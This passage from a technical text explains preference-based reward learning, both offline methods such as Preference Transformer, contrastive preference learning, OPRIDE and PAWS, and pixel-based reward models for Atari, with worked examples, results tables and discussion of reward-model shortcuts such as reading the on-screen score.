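Even tasks with the same name can differ. *PAWS* (2026) uses a version of Meta-World that randomises the goal and the robot's starting position and removes the previous step's measurements from the observation. One of the methods it tested, DPPO, succeeded at Button Press only 15 percent of the time with 500 labels. This result isn't comparable to the 100 percent that Cao and colleagues report for the task of the same name, because the task versions differ and DPPO had to learn from a fixed dataset. Comparisons within a single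 paper are safer. Park, Liang, Cao, Driss and their colleagues all ran PEBBLE alongside their own methods, so each group at least measured its improvement over PEBBLE on the same version of the task.

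## Learning a reward from recorded behaviour

In most of the experiments so far, the agent kept producing new behaviour for the judge to compare. On a physical robot this is slow and can cause damage, but recordings of earlier behaviour often exist. Offline preference learning uses these recordings as a fixed dataset of states and actions without rewards. A judge compares a few pairs of clips from the dataset, and the agent can't try new actions during training. Researchers can share the human comparisons along with the recordings, as in the crowd-sourced collection Uni-RLHF.

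### Two stages and their errors

The usual method first trains a reward model on the compared pairs and uses it to give every step in the dataset a reward. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on the relabelled dataset.

Ordinary Q-learning does badly in the second stage. It predicts values for actions that nobody recorded, and if one of these predictions is far too high, the agent adopts the action and never finds out. Most of the experiments below use implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates values only from recorded actions. Its policy imitates those actions, each with a weight of

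$$e^{\beta A(s,a)}$$

where $A$ is the estimated advantage. With $\beta = 3$, an action with an advantage of 0.5 counts 4.5 times as much as one with an advantage of zero.

The reward model is the weaker part because it learns from so little data. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) plots learned rewards against true ones on two walker tasks. The learned rewards clustered in the middle of the range, and policies based on them scored much lower than policies based on the true reward. If an online agent exploits such an error, the resulting behaviour appears in its next clips and the judge can reject them, but in offline learning the error stays. Comparisons also constrain only the total reward of a clip, while the second stage relies on the reward of each step.

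### Rewards that depend on earlier steps

The standard reward model scores each step separately and gives all steps in a clip equal weight. Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Transformer*, doubt that people judge this way. People watch a clip in order, so earlier events affect how they judge later ones. If a hopper is upside down in mid-air, its current posture may not show whether this is its first somersault or its second. People also weigh striking moments, such as a fall, heavily.

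Their model replaces the sum of rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula with a weighted sum,

$$S = \sum_t w_t\,\hat r_t$$

A transformer, a network in which each step can draw on information from other steps, computes both the reward $\hat r_t$ and the weight $w_t$. The reward depends only on steps up to $t$, while the weight depends on the whole clip. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose one clip shows a robot walking well for nine steps, with a reward of 1 each, and then falling, with a reward of −4. A second clip shows a robot shuffling along with a reward of 0.4 per step. If all steps have equal weight, the first clip averages 0.5 and scores higher than the second. If the fall has a weight of 0.28 and the other steps 0.08 each, the first clip scores −0.4, which is lower than the second.

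In clips of an ant in a maze, the weights rose sharply when the ant turned towards the goal or flipped over. The program discards these weights when it labels the dataset and keeps only $\hat r_t$. The policy also takes only the current state as input, so it can't distinguish two situations that differ only in their history, even when the reward model scores them differently.

Kim and colleagues compared the clips themselves, making between 100 and 1,000 comparisons per dataset. Most sets took them ten minutes or less. Each row of the table is an average over four datasets. The first two rows are scores where 100 is expert level, and the last is a success rate in percent.

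| Task | True reward | One step at a time | Earlier steps, equal weights | Preference Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant in a maze | 58.8 | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Hopper and walker | 84.4 | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | 78.6 | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

The gain varies widely between datasets. On one hopper dataset, the score rose from 11.6 with the one-step reward to 84.5, while on the matching walker dataset it fell slightly from 72.1 to 71.3. The third column comes from an LSTM, an older kind of network with memory, so memory alone doesn't account for the improvement. The clearest evidence for using history comes from a separate demonstration, in which the hopper learned a double backflip from 300 human comparisons but failed to learn it with a one-step reward.

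### Learning the policy directly from comparisons

Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, do without a reward model altogether. They assume, like Knox and colleagues, that judges prefer the clip with less regret, which is the clip with the larger sum of optimal advantages. If an agent maximises reward plus an entropy bonus with weight $\alpha$, its optimal policy satisfies

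$$A^*(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi^*(a \mid s)$$

The actions with the highest advantage are simply the ones this policy is most likely to choose. The program can therefore put the policy's own log-probabilities into the Bradley-Terry formula. For a chosen clip (+) and a rejected clip (−), the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{S^+}}{e^{S^+}+e^{S^-}}, \qquad S = \sum_t \gamma^t \alpha \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)$$

With $\alpha = 1$ and no discounting, suppose the policy gives the actions in a chosen three-step clip probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4, whose product is 0.1, and those in the rejected clip 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, whose product is 0.01. The predicted probability of the judge's choice is then 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01), or about 0.91. Training raises this probability by making the chosen actions more likely relative to the rejected ones. This is ordinary supervised learning, with no rewards or predictions of future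 reward. Using action probabilities also fixes the zero point of the advantages, which comparisons alone leave undetermined, because adding a constant to every advantage would make the probabilities no longer add up to 1.

Another problem with a small dataset is that the loss doesn't change if the policy halves the probability of every recorded action in both clips and moves the freed probability to actions nobody recorded. Hejna and colleagues therefore multiply $S^-$ by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.5$, halving the probabilities in the example raises the loss from 0.69 to 1.34, which discourages the policy from moving away from the recorded actions.

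The tests used six Meta-World tasks, with 64-step clips from policies that succeeded about half the time. A script labelled the clips using an expert agent's value estimates, so the labels followed the regret model that the method assumes. With 10,000 comparisons of state-vector clips, the method beat earlier methods on five of the six tasks. It did even better when the script compared every possible pair among 2,500 clips. That is about 3.1 million comparisons, and even an efficient sorting procedure would need around 25,000, so no human judge could realistically rank the clips this way.

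The researchers then replaced the state vectors with camera images of 64 by 64 pixels to test continuous control from images, which the 2017 experiments had not done. With 10,000 comparisons, the method did about as well as a two-stage method with IQL. With the full ranking, it was ahead on four tasks and level on a fifth. It trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the two-stage method. The two-stage method did substantially better from images than from state vectors, even though state vectors are more exact. Hejna and colleagues suspect that this was because they applied random shifts to the images during training, which has no equivalent for state vectors.

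Hejna and colleagues also used human labels from Kim and colleagues, 100 or 500 per dataset. Because there were so few labels, they first had to train a model to predict which of two whole clips the judge would choose, then use it to label many more pairs. The method scored 109 against 87 for Preference Transformer on one hopper dataset, but 48 against 77 on one walker dataset. They learned that a single person had labelled the walker data using rules planned in advance, and those rules may not match the regret model.

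### Ten well-chosen questions

An offline program can't create informative clips, but it can search the dataset for them. In *OPRIDE* (2026), it trains two reward models and a value function $V$ for each, then picks the pair of clips $\tau_1, \tau_2$ that maximises

$$\bigl|\,(V_1(\tau_1)-V_2(\tau_1)) - (V_1(\tau_2)-V_2(\tau_2))\,\bigr|$$

Suppose the first value function gives the two clips 8 and 3, a difference of 5. If the second gives them 4 and 6, a difference of −2, the result is 7, the gap between those differences. The two functions prefer different clips, so the judge's answer will contradict one of them. If the second function instead gives 10 and 5, the result is 0 because both functions agree on how much better the first clip is.

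The developers use values because reward models may disagree most about behaviour that a good policy would avoid anyway. The program also gives less weight to predictions on which the value functions disagree, multiplying the predicted future reward by 0.7 instead of 0.99 for the 30 percent of steps with the largest disagreement.

With ten scripted comparisons per task, OPRIDE's average normalised return on ten Meta-World tasks was 65.3, compared with 57.0 for the next best method and 31.4 for Preference Transformer. On some tasks, the choice of questions made a large difference. In sweeping, OPRIDE scored 78.5, compared with 28.7 when questions were chosen at random and 18.2 when they were chosen by reward disagreement. Ten comparisons weren't enough for hammering, where the score rose from 50 with ten to 76 with 20 and 80 with 100.

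### Weighting whole clips

*PAWS* (2026) addresses the gap between clips and steps. Its model learns an advantage for each step, but where IQL would use these uncertain values one by one, PAWS imitates every action in a clip with the same weight,

$$e^{A(\tau)/\lambda}$$

where $A(\tau)$ is the clip's total advantage. A small $\lambda$ concentrates the weight on a few of the best clips. The program sets it so that, on Meta-World, about 10 percent of the clips effectively count.

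In the main tests, a script labelled 50 or 500 pairs. The table shows success rates in percent, averaged over ten runs. Imitation copies the recorded clips, ignoring the labels, and the PAWS results are for its transformer version.

| Task | Labels | Imitation | Contrastive preference learning | Preference Transformer | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window Close | 50 | 69 | 64 | 86 | 94 |
| Window Close | 500 | 91 | 85 | 96 | 98 |
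| Peg Insert Side | 50 | 33 | 32 | 33 | 24 |
| Peg Insert Side | 500 | 48 | 68 | 80 | 81 |
| Average of ten tasks | 50 | 46.2 | 42.9 | 50.1 | 51.6 |
| Average of ten tasks | 500 | 57.3 | 67.6 | 73.5 | 78.2 |

Fifty labels were nearly enough to solve the window-closing task. On the peg task, no method in the table did better than imitation with 50 labels, but 500 labels made a large difference. Imitation improved too, presumably because 500 pairs contain more recorded behaviour, so the extra labels don't account for all of the gain.

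Weighting whole clips seems to help. With 500 labels, the average success rate was 78 percent, compared with 63 to 67 percent when the same kind of model weighted single steps. But the recordings came from four policies of different skill, so a clip was usually good or bad throughout. The developers expect single-step weights to do better if quality varies within a clip. The locomotion results also depend on the network. On the half-cheetah with 50 labels, PAWS with a simpler network had an average return of 810, below the 1,019 for imitation.

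Ten people then each compared 50 pairs for two of the tasks. PAWS opened a door in 82 to 86 percent of attempts, depending on the network, compared with 77 percent for Preference Transformer and 74 percent for imitation. Rankings of methods don't always carry over between papers. On the peg task in *OPRIDE*, contrastive preference learning scored 55 and Preference Transformer scored 17. In *PAWS*, the two were level with 50 labels, and Preference Transformer was ahead with 500.

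### Learning from the dataset before any labels

The unlabelled recordings also show what leads to what. Yang and colleagues learn this first, before any comparisons. Their program estimates how often the agent will visit each state $s'$ if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows a given policy, with later visits counting for less. It represents this number as a product of two learned lists of numbers,

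$$F(s,a,z)^\top B(s')$$

The value of an action is the sum over states of expected visits times reward. Each reward function therefore corresponds to a vector $z$ of up to a few hundred numbers, and the policy for that reward picks the action with the largest $F(s,a,z)^\top z$.

Only $z$ has to be learned from the comparisons. Each clip has an average $B$, and training moves $z$ towards the averages of preferred clips and away from those of rejected ones. Yang and colleagues' derivation assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of the numbers in $B$, although they describe the method as avoiding a reward model. This reward is close to the linear rewards of the early methods, but its features are learned from the recordings instead of designed by hand. A second phase then adjusts $F$ and $B$ to the task.

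One study used 2,000 scripted labels on Control Suite recordings of an agent that had explored without any task. Its method scored 962 out of 1,000 on walking, while none of five other offline methods exceeded 220. With only 200 labels, its average score on the four-legged robot fell by only about 10 percent. But it scored 6 on a task that involved moving a point to the bottom right of an arena, because the agent rarely went there in the recordings.

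To test whether a reward model would do as well as their full method, the researchers added one to their pretrained system. On the cheetah, the best other method averaged 313, the pretrained system with a reward model 537, and the full method 622, so most of the gain came from pretraining. On the four-legged robot, the figures were 631, 714 and 847, so the change in how the system used the comparisons contributed more than pretraining did.

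### Good scores from wrong rewards

A high score after offline training may not show that the learned reward is good. Li, Misra and colleagues found that offline agents can perform well even with wrong rewards, and called this a survival instinct. One reason is that an agent can do well by imitating a good dataset. In IQL, if every reward is zero, every advantage is also zero, so all recorded actions have equal weight and the policy imitates the dataset.

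OPRIDE tested this by training agents on rewards that were all zero, random, or the true reward with its sign reversed. The table shows five of the seven tasks.

| Task | Zero | Random | Reversed | Learned from ten comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee Push | 7.6 | 5.8 | 0.7 | 59.4 |
| Sweep | 29.0 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 78.5 |
| Hammer | 38.1 | 46.1 | 22.6 | 50.3 |
| Push | 57.5 | 34.4 | 4.6 | 59.1 |
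| Soccer | 33.3 | 41.1 | 44.0 | 45.4 |

In reply to the objection, they point out that the learned reward beat the wrong ones on most tasks, which they attribute to harder data. All of the earlier study's recordings came from a noisy version of a script that solves the task. Only 5 percent of their own recordings did, and the other 95 percent came from a policy that often acted at random.

The reply is convincing for Coffee Push and Sweep. The Soccer score doesn't show that the learned reward is good, since the reversed reward did almost as well. On Push, a reward of zero did about as well as OPRIDE and far better than the four competing methods, which scored between 2 and 31. The rewards those four methods learned from ten comparisons were apparently worse than no reward. The Push result is puzzling, though, because the paper elsewhere reports a score of only 1.2 for imitation on that task,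 and running IQL with a zero reward should be nearly equivalent to imitation.

Yang and colleagues avoided D4RL, a widely used collection of recordings, because of this problem. Kim and colleagues took their maze, hopper and walker datasets from it. On one walker dataset, the true reward and all three learned rewards led to scores between 108 and 110, so that result doesn't show whether a reward model is good or poor. The hopper dataset on which scores ranged from 12 to 85 is better evidence, because the choice of reward model clearly affected the policy.

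## Learning a reward from raw pixels

For the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues needed a reward model that could learn its own features from the screen image, so they used a convolutional network. Ibarz and colleagues kept the same layers a year later.

### Filters in place of hand-designed features

A convolutional network processes an image with small grids of weights called filters. The program places a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the brightness of the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. It then moves the filter a few pixels along, a distance called the stride, and repeats the sum until it has covered the image. The sums form a new, usually smaller image called a feature map.

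Suppose a 3 by 3 filter has weights of −1 in the left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right, and pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. The weighted sum of the pixels is 0 on a uniform patch and can reach 3 where a dark background meets a bright object on the right. The feature map therefore marks the left edges of bright objects, wherever they are on the screen.

These weights start out random, and training on the comparisons adjusts them. The next layer applies its own filters to the feature maps, so it can combine simple patterns into larger ones. For example, a left edge with a right edge two pixels further along could be a Pong paddle.

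Because the network multiplies negative values by 0.01 between layers, it can give a higher reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball, which a weighted sum of pixels can't do. For example, earlier layers might produce one number that is 1 when the ball is near the top of the screen and 0 otherwise, and another that does the same for the paddle. A unit that adds the two and subtracts 1 then outputs 1 if both are near the top, 0 if only one is, and −0.01 if neither is. A second unit can do the same for the bottom of the screen, and the reward can be the sum of the two units' outputs.

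Reusing each filter across the whole image also reduces the number of weights. The first layer of the Atari reward model turns 28,224 inputs into 10,816 outputs. A separate weight for each input-output pair would require about 305 million weights, while the filters need only 3,152 parameters. Reuse also means that a filter that learned to detect the ball on the left of the image can detect it on the right.

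### From four frames to one number

The agent acts 15 times a second, once every four frames of the game. At each step the program takes the brighter value of each pixel from two adjacent frames, because some games draw an object only in every other frame. It converts the result to grey, shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels and stacks it with the images from the three previous steps, which gives 84 × 84 × 4 = 28,224 numbers.

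The stack of four images lets the network detect movement. Each filter in the first layer has separate weights for each image. If a filter has a weight of 1 on the newest image and −1 on the one before, its output is zero wherever nothing has changed. Many rewards in these games also come from a change, such as a brick disappearing in Breakout, and a single image shows the gap but not when the brick disappeared.

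In *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*, Rahtz reports that using the difference between frames made his simplest task work much better. The size of the improvement made him suspicious. Subtracting frames had removed the background, which gave him the clue to his normalisation error.

Four images span only a fifth of a second, so the reward can't depend on earlier events unless their effects are still visible on the screen. For rewards that depend on earlier events, Christiano and colleagues suggest a recurrent network, which has a memory, but they didn't use one for Atari.

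The table follows one observation through the network. It assumes that filters never extend beyond the edge of the image.

| Layer | Output | Numbers in the output | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 84 × 84, 4 images | 28,224 | – |
| 16 filters of 7 × 7, stride 3 | 26 × 26, 16 maps | 10,816 | 3,152 |
| 16 filters of 5 × 5, stride 2 | 11 × 11, 16 maps | 1,936 | 6,416 |
| 16 filters of 3 × 3, stride 1 | 9 × 9, 16 maps | 1,296 | 2,320 |
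| 16 filters of 3 × 3, stride 1 | 7 × 7, 16 maps | 784 | 2,320 |
| 64 units, each connected to all 784 numbers | 64 numbers | 64 | 50,240 |
| Reward | 1 number | 1 | 65 |

Each number in the last set of maps depends on a 43-by-43-pixel area, about a quarter of the screen. The 64 units combine all these areas, so they can relate a ball on one side to a paddle on the other. The final number is the reward for one step, and each clip has 25 steps.

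### 64,513 parameters and 5,500 answers

The table's parameters total 64,513, and more than three quarters of them are in the layer of 64 units. (If the program padded the edges of each image with zeros, the maps would be larger and the total would be about 215,000.) The filters are the same everywhere on the screen, but the 64-unit layer has separate weights for each position, so it has to learn from the comparisons how the ball's position affects the reward.

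The 5,500 answers for one game total less than 700 bytes at one bit each, while a single observation takes 28,224 bytes at one byte per pixel. Ibarz and colleagues call preferences an inefficient way to get information from people, since one person supplies only a few hundred bits an hour.

The network has about 12 parameters for each comparison, versus 8 on the half-cheetah. The ratio is worse during training because the program keeps only the latest 3,000 comparisons. If it holds out 37 percent of those, it fits the network to about 1,900 at a time, or 34 parameters for each comparison.

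With these ratios, the network could reproduce the judge's answers by recognising particular clips. Learning is still possible, because the parameters aren't independent and the 5,500 pairs contain 275,000 observations.

### Keeping the network from recognising clips

The Atari reward model has the same self-adjusting L2 penalty on its weights as the robots' reward models, plus several other safeguards.

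Dropout keeps the network from relying on a single output that happens to identify one clip. Christiano and colleagues set a random half of the convolutional layers' outputs to zero at each training step. Neighbouring values in a feature map are similar, though, so if one is missing, the next carries much the same information. Ibarz and colleagues therefore drop whole feature maps at a time.

Batch normalisation measures the mean and spread of each filter's output over the current batch of training examples, then shifts and rescales the output so that both take standard values. It is mainly used to make training more stable. It also limits memorisation somewhat, because the measured mean and spread depend on which clips are in the batch, so the same observation produces slightly different values each time. The effect on memorisation is probably modest here, since a batch of 16 pairs contains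 800 observations.

Ibarz and colleagues also add random noise to the input, with an amplitude of 0.1 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). With this noise, the exact shade of a single pixel no longer identifies a clip. Large shapes remain clear because a filter that averages 49 pixels reduces the noise to about 0.014.

Their last addition is a penalty on the squares of the predicted rewards. Suppose that, to fit the comparisons, one clip's total reward must exceed another's by 5. The network could give each of the 25 steps in the better clip a reward of 0.2 and each step in the other clip 0, which makes the squares add up to 1. Rewards of 0.1 and −0.1 produce the same difference, but their squares add up to only 0.5. The penalty thus keeps rewards close to zero. It also determines their offset, since adding a constant to every reward doesn't change comparisons between clips of equal length.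 As a side effect, the penalty favours spreading the credit over many steps, because a single reward of 5 at the decisive moment has a square of 25.

It is hard to tell which of these measures matter. Rahtz's published code uses only dropout, and he used it to train one agent to play Pong from scripted labels and another to keep level with other cars in the racing game Enduro from human labels. His dropout code also had a bug at first. The network processes the two clips of a pair separately, and it dropped different outputs for each. When he fixed this, training stopped working, although the reward model predicted comparisons just as accurately.

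Rahtz also doubts how much these networks generalise. While training the Enduro agent, he gave enough answers to cover nearly every position a car could have on the road, so the network may have memorised them. A change of scenery is a better test. Christiano and colleagues' 2017 reward model had trouble with this, and their Enduro agent drove less reliably when the background changed. Rahtz avoided the problem by stopping each race before the weather changed. He suggests randomly recolouring the frames during training as a possible remedy.

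Ibarz and colleagues checked how closely their reward model fitted the answers it was trained on. On Beamrider, Breakout and two other games, the loss came fairly close to the lowest possible value, which depends on the share of ties. On Enduro it was more than four times that value. Enduro awards points continuously according to speed, so the script often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because of a single point. The network didn't reproduce these choices, which suggests it hadn't memorised its clips. It did learn that crashes are bad, and the agent drove well.

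### Why the score had to be blacked out

Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black area in all seven games, because a reward model might otherwise only have to detect that the digits had changed. They also covered the speedometer in Enduro and, in BeamRider, the number of enemy ships left, which presumably drops whenever the agent shoots one.

Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, tested what happens if the score stays visible. They trained convolutional reward models on the true reward of each step instead of on comparisons. Then they blurred one part of the screen at a time and measured how much the predicted reward changed. In Breakout, blurring the ball usually had the largest effect, but in Seaquest, blurring the score did.

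The games differ because Breakout updates its score one step after the reward, too late to help predict it, while Seaquest updates its score immediately. A one-step delay would probably offer little protection if the model learned from 25-step clips, since nearly every score change would still fall in the same clip as its reward. Blanking the score may therefore be even more important for methods that learn from comparisons.

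When Michaud and colleagues removed the score after training, the reward predictions stayed the same in Breakout but became very noisy in Seaquest. Agents trained on the Seaquest reward model scored 540 without the visible score, compared with 712 with it. The noisy reward can't fully explain this drop, because the scores of agents trained on the true reward fell even further, from 1,746 to 934.

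Policies can also come to depend on the display. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) describes an agent that had learned to play Amidar, a maze game. When the researchers changed only the displayed score, the agent played worse. One of their hypotheses is that the agent had learned which action to take at each score, which is possible because the game unfolds the same way every time.

In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) learned rewards from ranked recordings of play, with the score and the number of remaining lives masked on the screen. In Breakout, their reward model then relied on the remaining bricks, which also indicate the score but are part of the game itself.

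Covering the counters removes the easiest shortcut, though a network can learn others. Michaud and colleagues also trained a reward model on a tiny grid world in which the agent earns 1 for moving onto a goal square. The agent covers the goal when it arrives, and the model learned to output 1 whenever no goal was visible. This was always correct on the training images, but when the researchers erased the goal from an image, the model still output about 1, even though the agent had not reached the goal. An agent trained on this reward would therefore be rewarded for destroying the goal if it were able to.

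### A misplaced black rectangle

Blanking the score can itself cause problems. Ibarz and colleagues' agent first imitated recordings of an expert player, then learned from comparisons. They accidentally blanked the score slightly differently in the recordings than in the agent's own frames. In games where the agent relied heavily on the recordings, this reduced its scores to zero.

The mismatch affected the policy network, not the reward model. Ibarz and colleagues don't explain why such a small difference did so much damage, but their training method suggests a reason. One term in the policy's loss trained it to rank the expert's actions above all others, and this term applied only to the expert's frames. If those frames had a distinctive black edge, the network could learn to copy the expert only when the edge was present, which it never was during the agent's own play. Noise and stronger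 regularisation might have made the policy less sensitive to the difference, but every version the researchers tried made the agent considerably worse.

### Failed attempts to learn vision more cheaply

Comparisons provide so little information that the reward model would benefit from another way to learn to process images. Ibarz and colleagues tried several, but none helped significantly. They suggest a reason only for why semi-supervised training failed, so the other explanations below are conjectures.

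Training became unstable when the reward model shared weights with the policy network. The policy network was the obvious one to share with because it trains on millions of frames from the same game and presumably needs to detect the same objects. The program normally keeps the reward model fixed for 100,000 steps while the policy updates every four steps. With shared weights, each of those 25,000 updates could also change the reward that the policy was learning to maximise.

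Copying weights from the policy to the reward model destabilised training too. The reward model's later layers have adapted to the outputs of its own filters, so new filters would abruptly change the reward for every observation. The policy also learned the copied filters under an earlier and possibly worse reward.

They next tried convolutional layers from a network trained on CIFAR, a dataset of small photographs, and layers with random weights. These slightly reduced the number of comparisons needed on a few games. Photographs have little in common with Atari's flat coloured shapes beyond simple edges, which are easy to learn anyway. The four convolutional layers also have only 14,208 of the 64,513 parameters, so even perfect filters would leave about 50,000 to learn from the comparisons.

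Semi-supervised training also uses frames that nobody has judged. Ibarz and colleagues tried a version in which a second network keeps a running average of the reward network's weights, and the reward network learns to give similar outputs to the second even when noise alters the image. This hardly reduced the number of comparisons needed and made training less stable. They aren't sure whether the technique is poorly suited to Atari images or to reward learning in general, but they point out that rewards can change abruptly between images that look almost the same. If a ball just touches the paddle in one frame and just misses it in another, only a few pixels differ, and a method that pushes similar images towards similar rewards will blur the difference between their rewards.

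Giving the reward model the agent's action as an extra input didn't improve performance either. The judge compares what happens on the screen, where the effects of a joystick movement appear within a few frames, so the action adds little information beyond the images.

Later image encoders have been more useful, but learning from pixels still takes more comparisons than learning from state vectors. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) starts from a much larger network, pretrained on the ImageNet photo collection. It uses 150 comparisons to begin adapting this network to a task, whereas its reward models for state vectors begin with 8.

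## Results on Atari games

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on seven Atari games: BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Qbert, Seaquest and Space Invaders. With scripted labels, they ran each setting three times and compared the results with those of agents trained on the true reward with the same algorithm. Each run lasted 50 million steps, or about 926 hours of play, of which the judge sees at most five hours when making 5,500 comparisons.

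### Seven games with scripted labels

The results varied greatly from game to game. In BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 labels matched or nearly matched the performance of agents trained on the true reward. In Seaquest and Qbert, they eventually came close but learned more slowly. In Space Invaders and Breakout, they never matched that performance, although they often cleared the first level of Space Invaders and scored 20 points in Breakout, or 50 with enough labels. For comparison, *Turning Sand to Gold* (2025) lists average Breakout scores of 1.6 for random play and 27.9 for humans.

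In Enduro, the player has to overtake other cars. Neither scripted labels nor the true reward worked well, because an agent that drives at random rarely passes one. If no clip shows the agent passing a car, comparisons can't teach it that passing is good.

(The paper is inconsistent about the number of labels. One sentence gives the Atari budgets as 350, 700 and 1,400, which are the budgets for the robots, while the results for individual games refer to 3,300 and 5,500.)

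Christiano and colleagues estimated that one Atari run cost about $25 for computing and $36 for labour. The computing was a day on a rented machine with 16 processors and one graphics card, and the labour was five hours at the US minimum wage, in which a person would make about 5,000 comparisons. Since the two costs were similar, they argued that reducing the number of comparisons further would save little. Five hours is slightly optimistic, since Ibarz and colleagues later assumed 750 comparisons an hour, which would raise the labour cost to about $48. The estimate also covers only one successful run, and a developer usually needs several attempts.

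### Keeping level with other cars

Christiano and colleagues also taught an agent in Enduro to stay level with the other cars, which the game doesn't reward. They judged the clips themselves, preferring those in which the agent neither passed other cars nor fell behind them. An empty road was also acceptable.

The agent learned to drive almost exactly level with moving cars for a substantial part of each episode. Training took about 1,300 comparisons, or one to two hours of judging, and 4 million frames of play. The agent had trouble when the background changed, such as when the race passed through snow, fog and night, so the comparisons apparently didn't cover enough of the scenery.

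As with the hopper's backflip, the evidence is a video and a short description, with no count of the cars the agent passed or the cars that passed it.

### Imitating an expert first

Ibarz and colleagues used six of the seven games, leaving out Space Invaders because they had no expert recordings for it. They added Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, in which an agent has to explore for a long time before it finds many points. To help with this, their agent first imitates an expert game tester, who recorded between three and nine episodes of each game. Training has four stages:

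- The agent trains on the recordings alone. It learns to value the expert's action above every other action by a fixed margin.
- The agent plays, and the judge compares up to 500 pairs of clips from its play. The reward model trains on the answers.
- The agent goes through the recordings again, this time with a learned reward for each of the expert's steps.
- The agent plays for 50 million steps while new comparisons arrive at a decreasing rate.

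The expert's steps stayed in the replay buffer throughout, so the agent kept imitating the expert while it learned from the comparisons. In some runs, the program also produced extra labels by pairing every clip from the first round of questions with a random clip from the expert's recordings and marking the expert's clip as better. This added 1,000 comparisons to the original 500.

The researchers tried budgets of 1,133, 1,700, 3,400 and 6,800 labels, with three runs for each. Adding comparisons to imitation worked better than imitation alone in seven or eight of the nine games (the paper gives both numbers). The clear exception was Private Eye, where comparisons made the agent much worse than imitation alone unless the program added the labels that required no human effort.

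The expert demonstrations for Montezuma's Revenge took 20 minutes in total to record, long enough for a judge to label 250 comparisons. In Qbert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 labels did better than one with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. Even a fifth of the demonstrations, typically a single episode, helped considerably. Ibarz and colleagues found that demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance.

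However, an hour of an expert's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a contractor's. The tester averaged 33,220 points in Montezuma's Revenge, while *Turning Sand to Gold* lists a human average of 4,182. For many tasks no such expert exists, which was one reason for using comparisons.

Recordings of the tester's play can also lower agents' scores. In Enduro, agents scored about 1,600 without them and 1,200 with them, probably because the tester averaged only 641. In Breakout, the best players break a tunnel through the wall so that the ball bounces around behind it and destroys many bricks. The tester never did this, but the automatic labels still marked the tester's clips as better, which lowered the agents' scores.

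Ibarz and colleagues describe their agents as superhuman in Pong and Enduro, but they measured this against the tester, who lost at Pong by an average of eight points. The agents also beat the human averages in *Turning Sand to Gold*. The Pong agent won by 19 points, compared with 14.6 for the average human, and the Enduro agent scored 1,200 points, compared with 740.

### Why comparisons alone failed in two games

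Without recordings, the agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, even with 6,800 labels. In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down ladders, jump over a rolling skull and reach a key before scoring any points, which an agent that presses buttons at random almost never does.

Both clips in nearly every pair therefore score zero, and the script labels the pair a tie. A tie trains the reward model to give both clips the same total reward. If all the labels are ties, the model fits them perfectly by giving every step the same reward. No policy is then better than any other, so the agent gets no signal to change its behaviour, and its next clips are as uninformative as the last ones. The script does penalise the end of a game, but this teaches the agent at most to stay alive.

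More labels hardly help. A budget of 6,800 comparisons covers 13,600 clips, so if one clip in 10,000 showed the agent taking the key, only one or two of them would show it.

Many agents trained on the game's score also fail this way, so comparisons aren't the main cause. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) reports that the deep Q-learning algorithm DQN and two of its successors, Rainbow and IQN, scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge after 200 million frames, or 50 million steps at the usual four frames per step. Two newer agents did learn the game from its score, with DreamerV3 reaching 2,524 points and the paper's own agent, Wayfarer, reaching 5,108. Better exploration might therefore replace the expert's recordings, although these two agents received the true reward whenever their exploration succeeded.

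Recordings solve the problem because an agent that imitates the expert reaches the key at least sometimes, so its clips differ in score and comparing them provides information. Human judges can also distinguish between two scoreless clips, but they did worse than the script on this game in the 2018 experiments.

### Learned rewards against the true reward

The table compares agents that used the same algorithm but different rewards. The agents with a learned reward had the recordings, 6,800 scripted labels and the free labels. The last column shows the expert's average.

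| Game | Learned reward | True reward | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeamRider | 4,100 | 5,170 | 16,204 |
| Breakout | 85 | 310 | 38 |
| Enduro | 1,200 | 1,930 | 641 |
| Hero | 35,000 | 106,000 | 71,023 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 3,000 | 4,640 | 33,220 |
| Pong | 19 | 11 | −8 |
| Private Eye | 52,000 | 42,500 | 72,415 |
| Qbert | 14,000 | 21,800 | 89,210 |
| Seaquest | 500 | 12,400 | 74,374 |

Agents trained on the learned reward scored higher than agents trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye. They scored 62 to 79 percent as much in BeamRider, Enduro, Montezuma's Revenge and Qbert, about a third as much or less in Breakout and Hero, and 4 percent as much in Seaquest.

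Ibarz and colleagues point out that the table's comparison is unfair to the learned reward. An agent with the true reward receives a number at every step, while 6,800 preference comparisons cover at most 340,000 steps, or 0.7 percent of the agent's experience. They expect that an agent that saw the true reward in only 1 percent of its steps would do very badly. This is a good argument that preference comparisons use feedback efficiently. But for someone choosing between writing a reward and collecting preference comparisons, the table is the right comparison, because any reward they wrote would work at every step.

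The agent did poorly on Seaquest for two reasons. First, without episode endings, it had little incentive to surface for air. Second, comparisons show which clip is better but not by how much, so the labels did not convey how large the bonus was for collecting divers and bringing them to the surface.

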